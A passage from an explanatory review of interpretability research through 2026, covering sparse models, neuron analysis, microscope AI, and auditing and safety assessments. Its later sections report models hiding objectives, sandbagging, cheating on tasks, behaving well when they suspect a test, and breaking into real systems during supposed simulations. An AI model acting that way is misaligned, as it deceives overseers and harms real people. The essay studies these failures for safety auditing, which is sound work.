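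| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets (right) |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of mistake, and the model made them. The prediction about long lists also held beyond the network they had analyzed, since ordinary models of similar ability failed on them too. The Distill group had asked for falsifiable predictions of this kind.

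A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applied the idea to individual weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. Olah's second test of full understanding was a theory that explains every parameter, and weight-sparse models come closer to allowing one than ordinary language models do.

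Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Even among these, the bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description had another 1,217.

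To learn about ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark feature and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that a readable sparse model could help researchers understand an ordinary model they can't read directly.

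### Reading neurons again

Dictionaries and sparse training both start from the assumption that neurons in ordinary language models are hard to interpret. Several researchers challenged that assumption in 2026. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles seemed to have one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

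Better tools and newer models explain some of this difference, but so does what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks neurons often grow by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related uses over time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knew this history would see one job that had expanded, though the neuron might look polysemantic to someone who saw only the final result. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentage depends on how one makes such distinctions.

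The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. This addresses researchers' old worry that weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, might carry much of the information.

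AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate texts about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Some neurons did have multiple unrelated uses, but usually only a few.

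Part of the old confusion may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is clear from the neuron's output, which is the name "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

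If these findings hold up, researchers could trace circuits in the model itself, without first training a dictionary that leaves part of it out. But even if every neuron has a clear description, explaining a single token from a large model still means putting many neurons together. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of neurons needed for each token fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

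### The other routes to scale

Besides hoping that features would become crisper, Olah had four main ideas for extending circuit analysis to larger models: recurring motifs, large-scale structure, large teams of human auditors and, as a fallback, automation.

Motifs have helped researchers recognize what they see, but have not much reduced how much there is to explain in large models. Equivariance simplified the curve circuit 50-fold because a formula connected its rotated copies. Recursive generalization explains why "diy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but it has no such formula, so researchers still have to find each neuron's offshoots. Gao and colleagues think sparse and ordinary transformers may share circuit motifs. They have proposed, but not yet built, a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what to look for.

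Researchers have made more progress on large-scale structure, though of a different kind from what Olah described. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the method measures how a small change in the residual stream there affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

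$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, and *t* and *t*′ are positions in the text. The researchers multiply a layer's activity by this average and then apply the model's usual last step. This gives a list of words that the activity tends to make the model use, now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included words such as "halfway" and "done", though neither was in the prompt or the answer.

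The directions that correspond to these words seem to act as a shared workspace that many parts of the model can read from and write to. When the researchers suppressed this workspace, the model still produced fluent text but did poorly at complex reasoning. Most of the model's features are outside the workspace, and the word lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers.

Olah had hoped for something like an organ that an auditor could study while mostly ignoring the rest of the network. The workspace is less self-contained. It can help an auditor find out what the model is working on, such as counting or social reasoning, but the circuits that write to it and act on its contents are spread through the network. It also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend the method.

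Auditing detailed circuits with large teams of people now looks impractical. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the attribution graphs for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per prompt, 1,000 people working 40-hour weeks could analyze about 13,000 short prompts a week. That might be enough to study a few important behaviors, but language models now often process thousands of words before they answer.

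Automation, which Olah liked least, has therefore become the most active of the four. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions in Tigges and colleagues' study, and Gao and colleagues expect people to need similar help with any complicated sparse circuit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took an approach that doesn't use circuits in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The pair works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in the middle instead of a list of features.

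The descriptions became more informative during training, although only accurate reconstruction was rewarded. Training did not directly reward truth, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. A good description of an activation identifies the information present but does not explain how the weights produced it. Christiano had hoped to automate the steps a person takes to understand a network, but this method replaces those steps with a model that is also hard to understand.

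### Who still wants to explain the whole network?

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from full reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well. The team measures its progress on tasks with testable results and encouraged other researchers to do the same.

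Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of models by breaking them into readable components, but over the previous year had shifted substantially toward work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating, and they increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes faults harder to catch by reading their output. Lindsey does not argue that full understanding is impossible.

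Others still defend the larger aim. Cammarata was long pessimistic about detailed understanding but now thinks its prospects may be far better than researchers feared. Cammarata's essay recommends ordinary science on neurons and circuits, with agents running experiments at scale. This research has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

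According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study and has since moved to the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A short description of a neuron's main function leaves out how strongly it fires, which earlier neurons cause it to fire, and how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. A measure of understanding that includes all of this could easily give a very small percentage, even if most of the descriptions are right. Both figures are rough estimates, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a network they understand.

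As of December 2026, nobody has fully reverse engineered a frontier language model. The closest anyone has come is again with a vision model. Cammarata describes the improved InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand", whereas Olah claimed to understand only 30% of the original's neurons. This is one researcher's judgment, and a weaker claim than having passed any of the tests Olah set out in 2021, such as rebuilding the network by hand. Gao and colleagues would like to see full explanations of language models, but they allow that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

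## Did microscope AI come about?

Microscope AI is a proposal to use advanced AI mainly as a source of knowledge. People would train a model on a large body of data, inspect its internals to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Someone who could read a neural network would learn about its subject as well as the network itself. For example, a classifier that can tell a hundred kinds of dog apart has learned something about dogs, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had learned to classify them himself from studying such models.

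Other designs rely on what a model does. An agent takes actions in the world, an oracle answers questions, and a tool produces some other useful output. According to Hubinger, Olah liked to explain the difference with Google Translate, a tool that turns sentences in one language into another. A microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge inside the network, which a linguist could use without asking for a translation.

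Olah credited the term to Nick Cammarata and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea. They had discussed something similar in a Distill essay, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. In an earlier essay, Olah had compared a network to a telescope, which changes the night sky into something people can see. People who look through it learn a little about the telescope and much more about the stars. He thought understanding a model had to imply understanding the data it works on.

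### Would a microscope be safer?

Olah was struck that people worried about the dangers of agents seemed to have accepted that someone had to build them. He believed systems trained by reinforcement learning could cause a much wider range of accidents than models that only learn to predict data. Microscope AI would let people benefit from a predictive model without giving it a task.

The commenters on Hubinger's post disagreed about where microscope AI's safety comes from. Steven Byrnes thought it came from the system not modeling the consequences of its own outputs. A system that never predicts how a reader will react can't choose an output in order to mislead the reader. An agent has to model the consequences of its outputs, since even a robot vacuum cleaner must predict what its motors will do. Byrnes thought designers could build an oracle that doesn't.

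Gurkenglas, another commenter, argued that developers have to find some way to reward an oracle for useful answers, but only have to show a microscope a situation and read the internal model it forms, because microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah said this matched his own reasons.

Ofer replied that a microscope has to be trained too. A network that learns to predict the next word is also rewarded for good answers, and it becomes a microscope only through how people use it after training. On this view, if a training method is too dangerous to use for an oracle, it is also too dangerous to use for a microscope.

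Gurkenglas's solution was to give the model almost no information about the universe, for instance by training it only on an abstract game, so that it could not tailor an attack to humans. Byrnes objected that such a model would be much less useful, since it would have learned nothing about, say, the cause of Alzheimer's disease. Byrnes thought ordinary prediction seemed safe, but was not certain. Byrnes half-jokingly imagined running the training in an underground bunker, cutting the power and digging out the computer to inspect it, but added that an ambitious system could still have left booby traps on the hard drive. Byrnes was optimistic that a safe method existed, but considered the question open.

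Ofer's objection seems right, and it limits the argument a good deal. Inspecting a model instead of using its answers removes the risk of acting on a manipulative answer, but it doesn't reduce the risks that arise during training or stop the owner from later turning the same network into an agent.

### Why Olah ranked it last

Olah ranked microscope AI fourth in importance among four uses for interpretability, after finding faults, designing models deliberately and giving feedback on how a model reaches its answers. He generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, so he was mostly betting on the other three uses, though he had not quite given up hope that the machine learning community might change direction. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a strong lead over its rivals might be able to stick with microscopes for some time.

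In 2021 Olah still called microscope AI harder to achieve than agents or oracles and "probably less competitive in some sense", but he found it beautiful. He could imagine a future in which AI was safe and people lived happily in a world they no longer understood, and he thought that would be sad.

Hubinger returned to the question in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He thought training a powerful predictor would probably be competitive, given the success of models such as GPT-2, but it was unclear whether people could extract what the predictor had learned at a reasonable cost. He was less sure that better human understanding could replace agents at all. It might be enough for high-level decisions, such as running a company or choosing research directions, but it would help much less with tasks such as driving, which someone still has to carry out even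 with a perfect understanding of them.

### From go to chess

Games were a natural place to look for early results because programs already played better than any human. When Filan reviewed Hubinger's post, go programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had changed their minds about corner openings after seeing which moves the programs chose, and they used the programs' estimates of who was winning to review their own games. Both uses relied only on the programs' outputs. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about go from a program's internals, although a few researchers had tried to visualize them. People did not even know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the only part of go with a satisfactory theory. Filan could not tell whether this was for lack of trying.

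The first results in chess concerned things people already knew. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, even though it had learned only by playing against itself.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions with a search that tries out possible continuations, and the method uses both:

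1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, prefer different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in training.
2. Take the continuation that the search chose and several that it rejected, and record the network's activity after each move.
3. Find a direction in that activity, using as few neurons as possible, on which the chosen continuation always scores at least as high as the rejected ones.
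4. Collect other positions where the same direction separates the chosen continuation from a rejected one.

In symbols, the direction *v* has to satisfy

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t$$

where *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ the activity along a rejected one. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

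Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and removed 27.1% of those remaining.

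Four of the world's best players then tried to learn the remaining concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told which puzzles shared a concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles and finally attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

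| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply more uncertainty. If scores fell on two of the 13 concepts and the total still rose by 11, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven, which is still reasonable evidence that the players improved.

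It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour helps White because the pawn move weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, whereas without the pawn on h6 the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two after studying AlphaZero's lines.

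The player may have grasped this particular concept, or the examples may have served as a general hint to look for slow and unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think players this strong are less susceptible to such hints. A comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers did make that comparison with the AI students, which learned more from the concept positions than from random ones.

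The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to group the positions, but the grandmasters learned from moves, much as the go players had. The method doesn't describe concepts in words, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may miss part of a concept. The study shows that a network's internals can help people choose what to teach, but it doesn't let them see the knowledge itself, as Olah's microscope would. AlphaZero was also trained by reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't test the safer kind of training that Olah had in mind.

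### Medicine and biology

The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 were a small early success for microscope AI, since researchers later found something similar in mice. More recent attempts have used models trained directly on biological data.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the most striking example, a possible marker of Alzheimer's disease. (Cammarata now works at Goodfire.) The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's from loose fragments of DNA in blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so Goodfire's team expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation.

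The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and measured how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the contribution, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Nobody had systematically studied fragment length in Alzheimer's, although cancer researchers already used it.

The team then tested the idea without Pleiades. They described each person's fragments with seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gives 2,478 candidate features, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. A simple statistical model used these 11 features to tell patients from healthy people. The team built the model with data from 81 people and tested it on 25 others from a separate study.

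The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5. Fragment length scored 0.78, methylation 0.55, and a third kind of marker 0.54. All three together scored 0.84. On Parkinson's disease data, the combined model scored 0.51, which suggests that it had not simply learned to detect any disease of the nervous system.

This knowledge did come from the internals, because the classifier's output was only a diagnosis. But the confirmation is weak. With 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for fragment length (0.56 to 0.95) overlaps widely with the one for methylation (0.29 to 0.79). The same team proposed and tested the marker, and larger tests were still under way. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease. In *Life Sciences*, the company calls the result the first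 major finding in the natural sciences from reverse engineering a foundation model, but "major" seems premature until someone else confirms it.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, had far more data. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from models that summarize abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. They then checked whether each feature predicted any of 141 diseases one to four years later. That makes 604,185 combinations, and at the usual threshold of 5% about 30,000 would look significant by chance alone. The researchers therefore divided the threshold by the number of combinations:

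$$\frac{0.05}{604{,}185} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-8}$$

Even so, 4,463 combinations passed, involving 397 features. When the researchers repeated the analysis on patients they had set aside, 69% of the associations held up at the original site. At a second site, 74% held up. At a third site, in another state, the researchers did not test the laboratory features, and 55% of the associations from scans and reports held up.

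Many of the associations were already well known. For example, a feature for cirrhosis predicted liver cancer at every site. Other associations linked known warning signs to additional diseases or were poorly documented in the medical literature. Radiologists' reports did not consistently mention almost half of the high-risk features from the scans. The researchers also had an AI agent search 342,647 papers for published markers and test them on the same patients. For each disease, they compared the ten best Glyph features with the ten best published markers. The Glyph associations held up 65% of the time and the published ones 41%, though the agent may have translated some of the published markers poorly.

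The features in this study came from inside the models, but the links to disease came from ordinary statistics on patient records, and finding them did not require reading any weights. The tests at other hospitals are much stronger confirmation than Goodfire has, but a single research team did them, and the associations do not establish what causes a disease.

### A model of the data or of the world?

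In Olah's analogy, the model is a telescope through which people see the data. Scientists usually want to know what produced the data, and a model can predict well without having learned that. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*".

In their clearest example, Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the paths of planets. The models predicted them accurately, but the researchers found no sign of Newton's mechanics in what the models had learned, so even perfect interpretability tools could not have found the law of gravity in those networks.

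Models of single cells have a similar problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) found that attention in these models captures which genes are active together but adds no unique information about which genes control which. Suppose that gene A switches on genes B and C. B and C are then active in the same cells, so connecting them helps a model predict gene activity, even though switching off B would do nothing to C. A biologist who took that connection for a mechanism in the cell would be wrong, even though the connection does exist in the model.

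Microscope AI has a better record at finding patterns than at finding causes. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders have found features in protein models that correspond to binding sites and other well-known structures. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) goes further. It reports finding a structure corresponding to blood-cell development inside scGPT, a model of single cells, and extracting from it an algorithm that is competitive with existing methods. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model by mechanistic interpretability. However, the evidence for the algorithm is the team's own, and blood-cell development was already well studied.

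Posner and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to learn reusable mechanisms from the start, and they propose a design for this, so they have a reason to stress the failures. Still, the orbit example is hard to answer, and it contradicts the hope that understanding a predictive model is enough to understand its subject. The problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules define everything about the game and anyone can test a concept by playing it out.

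### Agents and written proofs

Olah was right to doubt that microscope AI would compete. By late 2026 the most capable AI systems work as agents, and many are built on language models that first learned to predict text. Agents also do part of the work of extracting knowledge from models. The blood-cell algorithm came out of an autonomous research loop that screened dozens of hypotheses, and Holland and colleagues released an interface that lets AI agents as well as doctors query their features.

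AI's new results in mathematics have reached people through its outputs, as written proofs. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof line by line without knowing anything about the network that wrote it, which removes much of the need for microscope AI. If a model diagnosing Alzheimer's from a blood sample outputs only a probability, there are no steps to check, and researchers who want to know what the probability is based on have to look inside the model.

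## Did reading a network's internals become a way to find and fix its faults?

Auditing models before release came first in Hubinger's 2019 account of the three uses for interpretability that Olah put ahead of microscope AI. Developers would examine a model with every tool they had, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. Ideally, they would also audit the weaker models that preceded it to catch problems early. Hubinger added that this would work only if the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

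Olah argued in 2021 that audits could reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. He pointed to CLIP, in which researchers had found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and parental status, while most work on bias dealt with a few categories such as race and gender. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". The example does not show how many other concerns the researchers missed.

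### The auditing game

The Clarity team wanted to find faults without relying on luck, and it measured its progress with a game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed. They may use interpretability tools but may not look at the pictures the network gets wrong.

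Planting a fault helps because somebody then knows the right answer. Olah hoped that auditors who could reliably find faults chosen by an opponent would also become more reliable at catching real ones. Hubinger's post gives no results, and in his review of it Filan wanted to know how the auditors had done since.

Anthropic later played a version of the game with a language model, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and its makers had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams had made productive use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that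 the teams needed the tools, and four teams with one model are a very small sample.

Amodei also wrote in his essay that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although he would bet strongly only on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years.

A team of auditors did badly in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They had to decide which of five language models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

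Linear probes, which read a model's internal activations, correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers and did much better than reading transcripts. But they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This always restored a sandbagger's full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the fault than at identifying it. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only afterward, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

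### Which tools help an auditor?

People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench for AI auditors, which can start fresh each time. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviors included flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems. The researchers taught each behavior with either sample conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, making 56 models in all (14 × 2 × 2).

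An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Neither this tool nor the next two best, which reached 53.2% and 51.6%, used the audited model's internals.

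Tools that read or changed the model's activity did less well. On the models easiest to audit, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

There were exceptions. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. With each of two outside tools, it did so in 15 of 16. For the model that cheated at programming, the autoencoder turned up a good clue, features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about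 coding and puzzles and missed the cheating.

The auditing agent is partly responsible for this result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce the right evidence without the agent drawing the right conclusion, and they expect this gap may narrow as agents improve. The comparison is still a fair test of how much the tools help in practice, and in 2026 they helped less than a good way of asking questions did.

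Planted faults may also differ from real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose fault developed more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about testing tools on planted behaviors in general, since it is unclear whether a tool that helps with those also helps with natural ones.

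### Inspecting only what changed

The Clarity team's other plan for auditing was model diffing, such as comparing a new model with a familiar one. In 2019 the team also thought of following a single model through training, so that an overseer could see what each stage changed.

The standard tool for this is now the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. Each feature *i* has a direction in model A and another in model B, and the lengths of these directions indicate which model uses it:

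$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

If the lengths are equal, the ratio is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to model A. An auditor would start with the features whose ratios are closest to 0 or 1.

Crosscoder training favors features shared by both models, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both reduces the error twice. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model and shared the rest between them. They also made the first crosscoder comparison of models with different architectures, which matters because new models often have new architectures.

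Researchers comparing the Chinese model Qwen3-8B with the American Llama 3.1 8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Turning the Qwen feature up or down changed how much the model censored its answers on sensitive topics. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. They found these features without searching specifically for politics or copyright, which comes close to what Olah wanted from an audit.

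In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the new method found more of the 102 that belonged to only one model, but it also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than checking one too many. That seems right as long as somebody has time to check. Their dictionary for Qwen and Llama had about 131,000 features, and the small share they reserved for features found in only one model comes to thousands of candidates.

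*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including an objective to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then trained a new autoencoder on the part of each model's activity that a dictionary built from other models could not explain. The top features responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes", and suppressing the features for an objective reduced the behavior from 100% to zero. But the researchers found these features by comparing conversations that showed the objective with ones that didn't, which an auditor can't do without already knowing the objective.

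Auditors can also compare models without examining their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a language model describes the behavioral differences between two others in plain words. This method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more abstract differences.

At least one laboratory has nevertheless started using model diffing in its work. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being tested developed during training. This is very close to the use Hubinger described in 2019.

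### Internal analysis in the 2026 safety assessments

Anthropic used analysis of the model's internals as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. Its alignment assessment combined interpretability investigations with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing, and found no evidence that the model had dangerous and coherent goals of its own.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment. The model had cheated on some of METR's tasks, and METR thought there might be similar undetected faults. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had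 not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR did not grade the interpretability evidence separately, so its review is not a judgment of the tools. But if internal analysis could have ruled out hidden goals, METR would have had much less reason to rely on the model's record in public use.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic again relied on an alignment assessment to support its claim that severe and pervasive misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that part of the report in October, working only from Anthropic's text. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

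Anthropic's risk report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines a misaligned computation as one that a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood it, for example by using "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

### When models suspect a test

METR's main worry about the Opus 4.6 assessment was that a model may recognize an artificial scenario and behave well for that reason. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not help, because a well-behaved model and one that has noticed the test can give identical answers. Any difference between them must be elsewhere, possibly in their internal activity.

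Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in 2026. AISI had tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with access to the internet. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models knew they were being evaluated. In principle, researchers could settle such a question by finding the features that represent being tested, suppressing them and running the test again.

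The usual alternative to reading a model's internals is reading its written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is now working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

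So far, investigators have found the most serious faults by reading text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during what they had been told was a simulation. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three, and staff came across the fourth while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious. Lindsey says the interpretability team contributed to this investigation, and thinks its tools are naturally suited to investigating what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That makes them useful for explaining a known fault, which is a different task from the one in the auditing game.

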